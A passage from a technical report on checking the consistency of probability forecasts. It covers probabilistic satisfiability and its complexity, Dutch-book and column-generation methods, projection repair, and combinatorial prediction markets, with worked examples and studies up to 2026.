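Finger's example has three observers of an ant colony. One reports that at least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves, another that at most a third have mandibles or cannot carry leaves, and the last that at most 15% have mandibles. All three can be right, as in Finger's solution, where 20% of the ants have neither trait, 5% have only mandibles, 70% can only carry leaves and 5% have both traits. If a tester reads the reports as exact figures, however, they contradict each other. Every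 ant fits at least one of the first two descriptions, and an ant with mandibles fits both, so those two percentages must add up to 100% plus the share with mandibles. They add up to 108.3%, which would make that share 8.3% instead of 15%. The tester would therefore find a guaranteed profit of about 0.022 from a contradiction that is not in the observers' actual reports.

The same table can show what the answers imply about a new event. The tester requires the weights to reproduce every answer exactly, then runs the program twice, once to maximise and once to minimise the total weight of the worlds where the new event happens. Computer scientists call this probabilistic entailment. *Consistency Checking and Querying in Probabilistic Databases under Integrity Constraints* (Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi, 2013) illustrates it with three uncertain records about one hotel. Records 1 and 3 describe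 expensive standard rooms, and record 2 describes a cheap suite. A standard room never costs more than a suite in the same hotel, so record 2 can't be true if either of the others is.

| Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Probability that 1 and 3 are both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | None fits: the records are inconsistent |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Exactly 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Anything from 1/4 to 1/2 |

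Someone who treated records 1 and 3 as independent would answer 1/4 in both of the last two rows. That answer is wrong in the second row and is the lowest possible value in the third. A narrower range makes the next question a stricter test. In the second row, any answer except 1/2 exposes a contradiction, while in the third the model could give a wide range of answers without contradicting itself.

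Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions about stock returns have only four worlds, so all these programs are tiny. With 20 unrelated events, the table has about a million rows, which a good solver can still handle, but with 40 events it has about a trillion.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

George Boole posed the problem of probabilistic satisfiability (PSAT) in 1854, and several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson brought it to artificial intelligence in 1986. PSAT assigns each probability to a logical formula, which may be a single event or a combination such as "A or B". Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that PSAT is NP-complete.

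One part of the proof shows that PSAT is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability. Any formula made of clauses that must all hold, such as "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C", becomes a PSAT problem if we give each clause a probability of 100% and ask whether these probabilities are consistent. A distribution can give every clause 100% only if all its weight lies on worlds where every clause is true. So a consistent distribution exists exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and a fast method for PSAT would also solve satisfiability fast. The other part shows that PSAT is in NP, which requires a short proof for every "yes" answer.

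Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that PSAT remains NP-complete even when each clause has at most two parts, a restriction that makes ordinary satisfiability easy. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Each country has three events ("France is red", "France is green", "France is blue"), each with a probability of 1/3. The only relations are that a country never has two colours and that neighbours never share a colour.

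If these probabilities are consistent, every world with positive weight gives a proper colouring of the map, because the three events for a country exclude each other and their probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one of them is true in each such world. Conversely, rotating the colours of a proper colouring (red to green, green to blue, blue to red) gives two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three gives every event its stated probability. Deciding consistency is therefore as hard as deciding whether the map has a three-colouring, which is NP-complete. This holds even though the forecasting questions are very simple, with every stated probability equal to 1/3 and every relation of the form "not both".

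The result also explains why a list of rules can't replace the full test. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) shows that once questions cover pairs of events, no list of linear rules that can be written out in polynomial time would catch every contradiction, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Ten relations like those Paleka and colleagues test can find many contradictions but will always miss some.

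### Consistent answers have a short proof

If $m$ stated probabilities are consistent, some distribution on at most $m + 1$ worlds reproduces them. That distribution is a witness to their consistency, and it is short enough to write down, even though a distribution over 300 events may spread its weight over $2^{300}$ worlds.

Start with any distribution that reproduces the answers and suppose that it uses more than $m + 1$ worlds. For each of those worlds, write a column of $m + 1$ numbers, a 1 followed by the world's $m$ table entries. Since there are more columns than numbers in a column, linear algebra guarantees that some combination of the columns cancels out. That is, there are numbers $c(w)$, not all zero, with

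$$\sum_w c(w) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_w c(w)\,v_i(w) = 0 \ \text{ for every question } i.$$

Replacing each weight $\pi(w)$ with $\pi(w) - s\,c(w)$ keeps the total weight at 1 and every marginal the same, for any number $s$. The $c(w)$ add up to zero and are not all zero, so at least one is positive. As $s$ grows from zero, the weights with positive $c(w)$ shrink until the first of them reaches zero, while all the others are still zero or more. The distribution then uses at least one fewer world. We can repeat this until at most $m + 1$ worlds are left.

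The drought and wheat table from the start of the report shows one such step. Its four worlds had weights of 0.24 (both), 0.06 (drought only), 0.21 (price rise only) and 0.49 (neither), and the model's answers were 30% for a drought and 45% for a price rise. With two answers, three worlds should be enough. Moving 0.24 from "both" to "drought only" and 0.24 from "neither" to "price rise only" changes the weights to 0, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The two probabilities are still 30% and 45%, but drought and price rise, which had a strong positive link, now never occur together. A witness therefore proves that the answers are consistent but doesn't show which distribution, if any, they came from.

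For 300 questions, the witness has at most 301 worlds. To check it, a computer confirms that each world satisfies the declared relations, that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the weighted totals match the answers. This takes roughly 90,000 additions. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also prove that the weights can be fractions with a modest number of digits, so writing them out exactly doesn't make the witness enormously long.

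### A Dutch book is harder to check

A Dutch book is also short, with one stake for each question, but it has to make the bettor a profit in every world. To confirm that it does, the tester has to search all the worlds for the one where the bettor does worst. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that this check is exactly MAXSAT, with the stakes as weights. MAXSAT is the problem of finding the assignment that satisfies the clauses with the greatest total weight, and it is NP-hard.

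Suppose each of 1,000 clauses has a probability of 100%, and a bettor sells a ticket on each one for 1/1,000 that pays back 1/1,000 if the clause is true. The bettor then gains 1/1,000 for every false clause. The bettor profits in every world if no assignment satisfies all the clauses, but breaks even in at least one world if such an assignment exists. These bets are quick to write down, but confirming that they form a Dutch book requires proving that the formula has no solution.

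Every consistent list has a witness, and whoever finds it can prove consistency to others, who can check it quickly. There is no similar guarantee for inconsistency. If every inconsistent list also had a short proof, NP would equal co-NP (the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs), and most complexity theorists expect that it doesn't. This is the reverse of most testing, where one failing case is enough to prove a failure and a pass can take forever to establish.

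Many individual Dutch books are still easy to check. The bets on A, B and C involve only three events, so a reader can confirm them from the 8-row table even if the model answered questions on 300 other events. Contradictions that appear only when many events are considered together take a lot of computation to check.

### Conditionals, products and independence

The test needs little change to handle conditional probabilities. If a model gives B a probability of 0.8 given A, the worlds where both are true must have 0.8 times the total weight of the worlds where A is true. This constraint is linear, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete when it includes such constraints.

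The betting program can miss contradictions between conditional probabilities, because the bookmaker refunds a conditional bet when its condition fails. Suppose a model gives 70% to a flood given a storm and 60% to no flood given a storm. A bettor who sells both tickets keeps 30 cents if there is a storm and gets nothing otherwise, so the guaranteed profit is zero. If the model also gives the storm a probability of 50%, the bettor can add a small bet against the storm and make money either way. A tester who uses conditional questions should therefore also ask for the probability of each condition.

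Requiring independence is a bigger change. Two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. If the model has stated those separate probabilities, the product is a known number, and the tester can add it to the list. If both are unknown, the constraint multiplies two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

The betting test is also no longer guaranteed to catch inconsistent answers. Suppose a tester declares A and B independent, and the model gives 50% to A, 50% to B and 50% to both. Independence requires 25% for both, so the answers are inconsistent. Yet no set of ordinary bets wins in every world, because a distribution that gives 50% to "both" and 50% to "neither" matches all three answers and makes every bet break even on average. De Finetti's theorem requires that any mixture of permitted distributions also be permitted. Here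 "both always happen" and "neither ever happens" each satisfy independence, but an equal mixture of them doesn't.

If the statements can include products of unknown probabilities, the problem becomes complete for the class ∃ℝ, meaning that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) places ∃ℝ between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that ∃ℝ is larger than NP, in which case methods built on satisfiability solvers won't carry over. The paper also proves that the problem becomes far harder again if the statements can use a summation sign to refer to exponentially many probabilities at once.

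Bläser, Dörfler and van der Zander (2025) explain in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* why the short proof can fail. A consistent set of answers still has a witness with few worlds, but the weights may need too many digits to write down in polynomial space. They also show that fixing in advance which events directly influence which others makes the problem ∃ℝ-hard, even if every statement concerns a single probability. This matters to a tester checking a model's answers against a causal diagram, since the diagram implies independence between events that it doesn't connect.

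### How hard are typical cases?

In *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2011, a different paper from the 1988 one), Finger and De Bona measured how often random instances come close to the worst case. They generated random three-part clauses, all of which had to hold with certainty, and added stated probabilities for a few single events. They then raised the number of clauses per event and recorded how often the result was consistent and how long the test took.

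They found a sharp change, called a phase transition, from consistent to inconsistent instances as the number of clauses per event increased. Almost every instance was consistent with few clauses per event and inconsistent with many, and the solver was quick in both cases. The slow instances clustered around the change, at about 4 clauses per event with 40 events and 4 stated probabilities, and at about 3.9 with 150 events and 12 stated probabilities. In ordinary satisfiability with three-part clauses, the change comes at about 4.3. The stated probabilities are extra constraints, so it makes sense that fewer clauses are enough to cause a contradiction.

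When Finger and De Bona translated each instance into one large satisfiability problem, instances near the transition were almost impractical to solve even with only six stated probabilities. Their better solver combined linear programming with repeated calls to a satisfiability solver, without writing out the whole table. Away from the transition, it took 0.76 seconds to show that an instance with 400 events, 400 clauses and 50 stated probabilities was consistent. It took 29.4 seconds to show that another, with 200 events, 800 clauses and 100 stated probabilities, was inconsistent.

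These times come from 2011, and today's solvers are better. Random clauses also don't look much like the relations between forecasting questions, which tend to come in tight groups (such as all the questions about one election) with few links between groups. That structure may well make the test easier. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for questions on at most two events each when the links between events form a tree, meaning no chain of links leads back to its start. The links among A, B and C in the example above form a loop, so the method doesn't apply there. Flesca and colleagues find similar easy cases for rules that forbid certain records from being true together.

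### Computing one probability from a consistent model

Reading a probability off a given distribution is a separate problem from finding out whether one exists, and it can be harder.

A Bayesian network is the standard way to describe a large joint distribution compactly. It gives each event a small table of probabilities conditional on a few other events, called its parents. With 300 events and three parents each, the tables hold at most 2,400 numbers, compared with 2 × 10^90 weights for the separate worlds. The network always defines a valid distribution, so its marginals are consistent with each other.

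A Bayesian network can encode any logical formula. Each of the formula's $n$ variables becomes a fair coin flip. Other events record whether each clause is true and whether all the clauses up to a given point are true, and each depends on only a few others. The last event is true exactly when the whole formula is, so its marginal probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$. Deciding whether this marginal is above zero solves satisfiability, so inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, as Cooper proved in 1990. Computing the marginal exactly counts the satisfying assignments, which makes the task #P-hard, as Roth set out in 1996.

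Deciding whether a probability exceeds some threshold, which is all many users need, is also hard. *Phase Transitions of PP-Complete Satisfiability Problems* studies questions of this type, such as whether the number of assignments that satisfy a formula is at least the square root of the number of possible assignments, and describes them as "in all likelihood harder than NP-complete problems".

Approximation helps only in some cases. An estimate within a factor of two must be zero when the true value is zero and positive otherwise, so computing one would also solve satisfiability. Estimating the probability of a single event to within a few percentage points is easy, since one can draw random worlds from the network and count how often the event occurs. But in 1993 Dagum and Luby proved that it is NP-hard to approximate conditional probabilities to within any fixed error below 50 percentage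 points.

A small construction shows why such a crude estimate can still be hard. It starts with a formula whose variables are fair coins and adds a fair switch, S, and ten spare fair coins. The condition G holds if either S is on and the formula is true, or S is off and all the other coins, including the formula's variables, come up heads. If the formula has no solution, G can only happen with S off, so the probability of S given G is 0. If the formula has even one solution, G can happen in at least 1,024 ways with S on, one for each result of the spare coins, but in only one way with S off. The probability of S given G is then at least 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. An estimate within 49 percentage points would therefore be enough to tell whether the formula has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem. Random sampling fails here because G is so rare that almost no sampled world satisfies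 it.

Finding the range of probabilities that many distributions allow can be easier than computing the exact probability under one distribution. For the database queries that Flesca and colleagues study, a polynomial number of calls to a satisfiability solver is enough to find the range. Assuming that all the records are independent leaves only one distribution, but computing the exact probability is then a #P-complete counting problem.

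An AI could therefore give inconsistent answers even if its joint distribution were sound, because it would still have to approximate most of the marginals that users ask for, and separate approximations can contradict each other.

### What the results of 2026 change

The completeness theorems above don't depend on any unproved assumption, so they hold whether or not P equals NP. They show that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. But many claims about how much time a problem must take assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which the algorithms of October 2026 refuted.

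The new algorithms are subexponential, which sounds faster than it is. Cook quotes a simplified version by Shiva Kintali, which for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ solves a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in at most

$$C_\varepsilon\,(n + m + 1)^{c_\varepsilon}\,2^{\varepsilon n}$$

steps. One can make $\varepsilon$ as small as one likes, but the constants $C_\varepsilon$ and $c_\varepsilon$ depend on that choice. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. For 300 variables, the square root is less than 3, so even with ideal constants more than 10^30 steps would remain. The square root doubles only when $n$ rises to its fourth power, which takes 300 variables to about 8 billion.

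The constants are very large. Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses is for the better of two versions of OpenAI's algorithm. The other version, in the body of OpenAI's paper, tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables. Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH* at the end of November.

PSAT also becomes much larger when translated into ordinary satisfiability. In Finger and De Bona's translation, the number of variables grows roughly as the cube of the number of stated probabilities, so 300 answers require at least tens of millions of variables. A subexponential search over that many variables is not guaranteed to be faster than a plain search through 2^300 worlds.

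The refutation has wider effects in theory. Szeider notes that every lower bound that assumes ETH or its stronger variant, SETH, now rests on a false hypothesis. One such bound concerns Bayesian networks, where exact inference is fast if the treewidth, a measure of how far the network's links are from forming a tree, stays small. In 2010 Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued that, if ETH holds, efficient inference in general also requires small treewidth. Their argument no longer holds, though its conclusion may still be true, since nobody has produced a fast method for networks of large treewidth. Anthropic's algorithm counts solutions as well as finding them, so the new methods apply to the counting problem that makes exact inference hard.

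Researchers have begun to rebuild such bounds on weaker assumptions. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) studies how to find a small set of variables that, once fixed, leave the rest of a formula with a tree-like structure. It shows that a substantially faster method for this would also solve satisfiability with three-part clauses in $2^{o(N/\log N)} $ steps for $N$ variables, which would beat even the new algorithms. A bound of this type does not need ETH, because it shows instead that an improvement on one problem would be a breakthrough on another.

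In November 2026, a month after the refutation, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a result in the opposite direction, that VP ≠ VNP. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) explains that no arithmetic circuit (a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications) of polynomial size computes the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of picking one number from each row, without using any column twice, gives a product of the picked numbers, and the permanent is the sum of these products.

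Permanents can be ordinary probabilities. Suppose that $n$ people each choose one of $n$ seats independently, and person $i$ chooses seat $j$ with probability $a_{ij}$. The chance that no two people choose the same seat is the permanent of the table of these probabilities. With two people, one choosing the left seat 70% of the time and the other 40%, it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The joint distribution is simple because the choices are independent, but no fixed sequence of additions and multiplications whose length grows only polynomially with $n$ computes this probability for every table.

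The result therefore limits a common approach to exact inference, in which software converts a model once into a sequence of sums and products and reuses it whenever the numbers change. For some families of models, that sequence must grow faster than any polynomial, which was a widely held conjecture before November. Designers can choose models that avoid this growth, but those models can express less.

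The proof does not show that computing exact marginals is hard for every kind of program. Gil points out that a computer can also work on the individual bits of numbers with operations such as AND, OR and NOT, and the proof leaves open whether using them could be faster. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) adds that an arithmetic circuit has to be right for all numbers, whereas an ordinary program may exploit knowing that its inputs are zeros and ones. For the same reasons, the proof doesn't settle P versus NP, which remains open. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites an Oxford researcher who thinks settling it will take new mathematical methods.

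VP ≠ VNP also does not rule out good estimates. A program that simulates the seat choices 10,000 times and counts how often everyone sits apart will usually come within one percentage point of the right answer, however many people there are.

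## Searching for inconsistencies without listing every outcome

The exact test has a constraint for every world, but only a few of those constraints decide the result. If 300 answers are consistent, a distribution over at most 301 worlds is enough to prove it. A tester can therefore start with a few worlds and search for more only when needed.

### Column generation

Operations researchers call this method column generation, because each world is a column of numbers in the repair program. It repeats four steps.

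1. Solve the linear program using only a short list of worlds. This gives the smallest repair those worlds allow and the best set of bets, or book, against them.
2. Search all possible worlds for the one where that book does worst.
3. If the book earns less there than on the listed worlds, add that world to the list and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise stop. The book guarantees its profit in every world, so no smaller repair exists.

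Step 2 replaces the full table with a search for the bettor's worst world. Ticket prices are fixed, so this is the world that minimises $\sum_i b_i v_i(w)$. Finding it is the same weighted MaxSAT problem that arises in checking a Dutch book. Each ticket the bettor sold becomes the clause "this event happens", and each ticket they bought becomes "this event doesn't happen", with the stakes as weights. The declared relations become clauses that must hold.

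An integer program, which is a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers, can do the same search. Each event $A$ has an unknown $x_A$ equal to 0 or 1, and each question about "A and B" has an unknown $z$ with $z \le x_A$, $z \le x_B$ and $z \ge x_A + x_B - 1$. The search is still NP-hard, but solvers for both kinds of problem are often fast in practice.

In the earlier example with three events, the model gives 50% to each of A, B and C and 0% to each pair being true together. The tester found a guaranteed profit of 1/12 using the full table of 8 worlds. The tester could instead start with only the three worlds where exactly one event is true.

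| Worlds on the list | Smallest repair | Best book against them | Worst world for that book | Profit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one true (3 worlds) | 1/6 | Sell A, B and C, staking 1/3 on each | All true | −1/2 |
| Also "all true" | 1/10 | Sell A, B and C, staking 1/5 on each; buy the pairs, staking 2/15 on each | Exactly two true | 1/30 |
| Also exactly two true (3 worlds) | 1/12 | Sell A, B and C and buy the pairs, staking 1/6 on each | Exactly one or two true | 1/12 |

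In the first round, equal weights on the three worlds give each event a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2, so the repair is 1/6. The bettor gains 1/6 from the book in each of those worlds, but if all three events happen, the bettor takes in 1/2 and pays out 1. Adding that world lowers the repair to 1/10. The new book does worst, and equally badly, in the three worlds where exactly two events happen, so the tester adds all three. The repair is now 1/12 and the bettor gains at least that much in every world, so the search ends without the tester having to add the world where none of the events happens.

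The search doesn't need to find the worst world every time, because any world where the book does worse than in any world on the list can improve the result. *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018), which tests whether observed choices could come from a population of rational consumers, therefore uses a fast heuristic. Only the last round needs an exact search, to prove that no improving world is left.

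A tester who only wants a yes or no can use Finger's version, which starts with some columns that break the declared relations and penalizes any weight on them. The program replaces them with columns that satisfy those relations, and the answers are consistent exactly when the total penalty can reach zero. The method in *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) saves more work by trying known columns before searching for new ones. Its worked example, about dengue, completes four steps this way.

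### Constraint generation

In the bettor's program, each world is a constraint instead of a column, because the book must earn at least the guaranteed profit in that world. Adding a column to one program adds a constraint to the other, as *Leveraging Analog Neutral Atom Quantum Computers for Diversified Pricing* (2025) explains for a different application. The bettor's side of the procedure is therefore constraint generation, which starts with a few constraints and repeatedly searches for one that the current answer violates.

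A tester can also add rules that all consistent probabilities obey, instead of adding worlds. Each rule that rules out some inconsistent probabilities narrows the allowed set toward the consistent one, whereas adding worlds expands a smaller set toward it. The tester finds the smallest change to the AI's answers that satisfies the current rules, looks for another rule that the changed answers break, adds it, and repeats.

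For the three events, suppose the tester starts with every rule about two events at a time. The model's answers satisfy all of them, so the smallest change is zero. A search for a broken rule then turns up

$$P(A) + P(B) + P(C) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ and } C) - P(B \text{ and } C) \le 1.$$

This rule is valid because the left side is 0 or 1 in every world. The model's answers make it 3/2, 1/2 too high. Spreading the correction evenly over the six answers changes each by 1/12. This one rule therefore proves that the guaranteed profit is at least 1/12, which column generation took three rounds to establish.

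### The verification gap

The worlds found so far give an upper bound on the inconsistency, because a repair that uses only some of the worlds is still a valid repair. The constraints found so far give a lower bound, because any repair must satisfy them. A book's profit in its worst world is also a lower bound. The verification gap is the difference between the best upper bound and the best lower bound.

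In the example, the first round of column generation gives an upper bound of 1/6. The lower bound is zero because the book can lose money, so the bettor would do better not to bet. After the second round, the upper bound is 1/10 and the lower bound is 1/30. After the third, both bounds are 1/12.

The lower bound can depend on which of several equally good books the solver happens to pick. In the second round, the solver could have placed the whole 2/5 stake for pairs on "A and B". That book does just as well on the four listed worlds but loses 1/10 if only A and C happen. The tester should therefore keep the best lower bound from any round, not the latest one.

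If the search stops early, both bounds are still valid, but a gap remains between them. For example, if the upper bound is 0.04 and the lower bound is zero, the answers may be consistent, and if they aren't, the guaranteed profit is at most 0.04. A lower bound above zero proves that the answers are inconsistent, while an upper bound of zero proves that they are consistent, because the listed worlds and their weights then form a probability distribution that matches every answer.

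If the tester searches with a heuristic, the upper bound is still valid as long as every listed world satisfies the declared relations. Rules found by a heuristic are also valid, and missing one only makes the lower bound too low. But a heuristic can't confirm how much profit a book guarantees. If it overlooked the worlds with exactly two true events, the tester would stop in the second round and report a guaranteed profit of 1/10. The most that any book can guarantee is actually 1/12, and the book from that round guarantees only 1/30.

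An exact solver that runs out of time is more useful because it usually also reports a proven bound. If it has proved that the book gets at least 0.02 in every world, that lower bound holds even though the search didn't finish.

### Markets that price combinations

These methods have been used most fully in prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. A market that sells tickets on combinations of events faces much the same problem as an AI that answers many related questions. The market must quote a price for any combination on request, and traders can take its money if the prices are inconsistent.

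Few people want to trade any particular combination, so such markets often use an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price. The best-known design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Let $s_w$ be the number of dollars the market maker owes traders if world $w$ happens. It keeps track of

$$C(s) = L \ln \sum_w e^{s_w / L},$$

and a trader who changes $s$ pays the resulting change in $C$. The constant $L$ sets how slowly prices move. The price of a ticket on a single world is $e^{s_w/L}$ divided by the sum of that quantity over all worlds, and a ticket on a combination costs the total for the worlds where it pays.

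With one yes-or-no event and $L = 100$, the price starts at 50 cents. A trader who buys 100 "yes" tickets pays $62.01, and the price rises to 73 cents. The market maker can lose at most $100 \ln 2$, or $69.31. One market maker covering every combination of 50 events risks only 50 times as much. Its prices are always consistent because they come from a single distribution over the worlds.

Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that computing these prices is #P-hard even for very simple bets, including bets on pairs of events. In a horse race where traders can bet only on which horse finishes in which position, the prices depend on a permanent, the quantity in the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Matching traders who want opposite sides of these bets takes only polynomial time, because it doesn't require summing over every possible finishing order.

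*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction for another market maker that also works here and shows how a price can reveal the number of solutions to a formula. Suppose traders have bought enough tickets on "A or B" and on "not A or C" that each statement multiplies the weight of every world where it is true by 100. Four of the eight worlds satisfy both statements and weigh 10,000 each, while the other four satisfy one and weigh 100 each. A ticket on any world that satisfies both therefore costs 10,000/40,400, or about 24.75 cents. Dividing 1 by this price gives 4.04, which rounds down to 4, the number of solutions. With large enough purchases, the same calculation counts the solutions of any formula made of two-part clauses, which is a #P-hard problem.

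### Generating constraints for a US election

Any consistent prices avoid Dutch books, so a market doesn't need the exact logarithmic ones. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012), in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, ran a small logarithmic market for each group of closely related tickets, which is fast but lets prices in different groups contradict each other. After each trade, their program looked for violations of three kinds of consistency rule and bet against its own prices until they were consistent with those rules again.

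The local rules relate the probability of a combination to the probabilities of its parts. For instance, the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the probability of A, and a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts.

Clique rules put a lower limit on the probability that at least one of several events happens. For any subset of the events, the limit is the sum of their single probabilities minus the sum of the probabilities that both events in each pair happen. The rule for A, B and C above is a clique rule with the probability of "at least one" replaced by its maximum of 1. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of events, so the program tries them all for small combinations and uses an approximate search for larger ones.

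Spanning-tree rules put an upper limit on the same probability, and subtract only enough pairs to link all the events without a loop. For three events, one such rule is

$$P(\text{at least one}) \le P(A) + P(B) + P(C) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(B \text{ and } C).$$

The strictest rule of this kind comes from the tree whose pairs have the highest total probability, which a standard algorithm finds quickly.

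Dudík and colleagues tested the design on a survey in which 16,000 people gave more than 300,000 probabilities before the 2008 US presidential election. The questions covered single states and combinations of up to three, such as Obama winning both Florida and Ohio. The program treated each answer as a trader with a fixed budget who buys until the price matches the answer or the money runs out. They could also run the exact logarithmic market maker on ten states, which have only 1,024 joint outcomes. It couldn't handle more than 20 states.

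On the ten states, constraint generation produced more accurate final prices than separate markets for all but the smallest budgets. It was also more accurate than the exact market maker on squared error, and about as accurate on the logarithmic score. The exact market maker's prices are already consistent, so removing inconsistencies can't explain the difference on squared error. Dudík and colleagues point to traders with large budgets, who can push a price too far towards 0 or 1. With the exact market maker, the price stays there until later traders correct it, whereas constraint generation immediately moves it back towards related prices.

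Clique and tree rules helped most when used together, since one kind limits probabilities from below and the other from above. With all 50 states, the design again beat separate markets. But on combinations of two states, the local rules alone did better than all three kinds of rules together.

### Repair by projection

Projection replaces inconsistent answers with the nearest consistent ones. Under the right conditions, this always improves the total score. Hess and Levine (2024) present this result, due to Predd and colleagues, in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. It applies to any scoring rule that rewards honest reporting, but the distance used to find the nearest answers has to match the score.

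For squared error, the matching distance is the ordinary straight-line one. If $q$ is the original list of answers, $r$ the repaired list and $w$ the list of 0s and 1s for the world that occurs, then

$$\lVert r - w \rVert^2 \le \lVert q - w \rVert^2 - \lVert q - r \rVert^2.$$

Moving the answers from $q$ to $r$ reduces the total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved, whichever world is the true one. This is because all the worlds lie on the far side of a flat surface that passes through $r$ at right angles to the line from $q$ to $r$, so $r$ is closer than $q$ to every world.

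In the three-event example, the nearest consistent answers are 5/12 for each event and 1/12 for each pair. If only A happens, the repair lowers the total squared error from 0.750 to 0.708. If A and B happen, the total falls from 1.750 to 1.708, and if none or all three of the events happen, it falls by more. Individual answers can still get worse. When only A happens, the repair has moved A's probability in the wrong direction, from 50% to about 42%. The guarantee covers only the total error over all the answers, which may also explain why the extra rules hurt the election market's prices for pairs of states.

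Dragonevskiy shows that a repair can't increase the total squared error even when a tester enforces only some of the rules, because the resulting larger shape still contains every world. The smallest repair from the linear program has no such guarantee. It limits only the largest change, so it may also move unrelated answers by the same amount in the wrong direction.

The choice of distance can greatly change the repaired probabilities. Suppose a model gives 99% and 50% for two wordings of the same question. Minimizing straight-line distance gives the average, 74.5%. Using the distance that matches the logarithmic score gives about 91%, because it takes the geometric mean of the odds. Both repairs are consistent, so the choice between them depends on which errors matter more.

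### A basketball tournament with 2^63 outcomes

In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016), Kroer, Dudík and colleagues tried to remove every inconsistency from a much larger market. They replayed 63,689 bets, such as "Duke wins more games than Cornell", from Yahoo's prediction game for the 2010 US college basketball tournament, in which 64 teams played 63 games.

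An integer program can describe all these worlds briefly. For example, three short constraints cover every possible combination of how many games Duke and Cornell win. Duke wins some number from 0 to 6, Cornell does too, and at most one of them can win five or more, because they would meet in the fifth round.

They repaired the prices with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which closely resembles column generation. It finds the prices nearest to the original ones that a mixture of the worlds on its list can produce. It then uses the integer-programming solver to find the world that would most reduce the remaining distance, adds that world to the list and repeats. The main difference is that distance is measured by a curved function that matches the logarithmic market maker, instead of by the largest single change.

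Each round also gives a verification gap, $g$. If the current distance is $F$, the true distance lies between $F - g$ and $F$. The distance here is also the profit available from removing the inconsistency, so with $F = 0.10$ and $g = 0.04$, the market maker can secure at least 0.06. Kroer and colleagues stop the search once they have secured a chosen fraction of the available profit or $F$ is negligible. If a new trade interrupts the search, they use the best result so far, provided it can't lose money.

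Each repair had 30 minutes on a standard workstation, and none finished until 45 games had ended. With 18 games left, at most 2^18, or 262,144, outcomes were still possible, few enough for the tester to list them all. The experiment shows that projection improves accuracy, but it is weak evidence that integer programming can handle 2^63 outcomes within half an hour. Newer solvers and hardware would presumably get further.

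Once the repairs were finishing, prices were more accurate than with fast linear rules alone. The median gain was 38% for basic questions, such as how many games a team would win, and 9% for the combinations people had bought. Averaged over every hour of the replay, the median gains were only 3.3% and 2.2%. That average includes the first 16 games, when the two methods were almost equally accurate. Without those games, the gains were 12.4% and 5.6%.

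Even before then, the program used the solver for its first step, which was to look, for each ticket, for one world where the ticket pays and another where it doesn't. If either didn't exist, the games already played had settled the ticket, so the program fixed its price at $1 or $0. This step was fast even on the full tournament.

### What recent markets give up

Bets on combinations have since become a large business. The US exchange Kalshi introduced them in late September 2025, and six months later they made up about 22% of its trading volume, according to *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026). In one week of September 2026, traders made 11.4 million such trades on 5.76 million different combinations.

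Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket get these prices from outside dealers, who quote a price for each combination a trader names, rather than computing them from a joint distribution. Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, collected 33 quotes for pairs that combined a basketball result with a tennis result. In 13 of them, the pair cost more than the less likely of its two results, even though two results together can't be more probable than either one alone. This doesn't necessarily create a sure profit, because the quotes are what a buyer pays, markup included, and the dealers may offer much less to someone who wants to sell.

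Rana and colleagues instead price everything from one distribution, described by a number for each event and a number for each pair. For 300 events, that is 45,150 numbers instead of 2^300. The model misses any dependence that doesn't show up in pairs. Suppose A is one fair coin landing heads, B is another landing heads, and C is exactly one of the two landing heads. Every pair of these events is independent, so the model gives all three together a probability of 1/8, although they can never happen together. Exact probabilities in such a model are also hard to compute when there are many events, so for the real Kalshi data they use an approximation called loopy belief propagation. The model is still a single distribution, but the approximate prices computed from it may be inconsistent.

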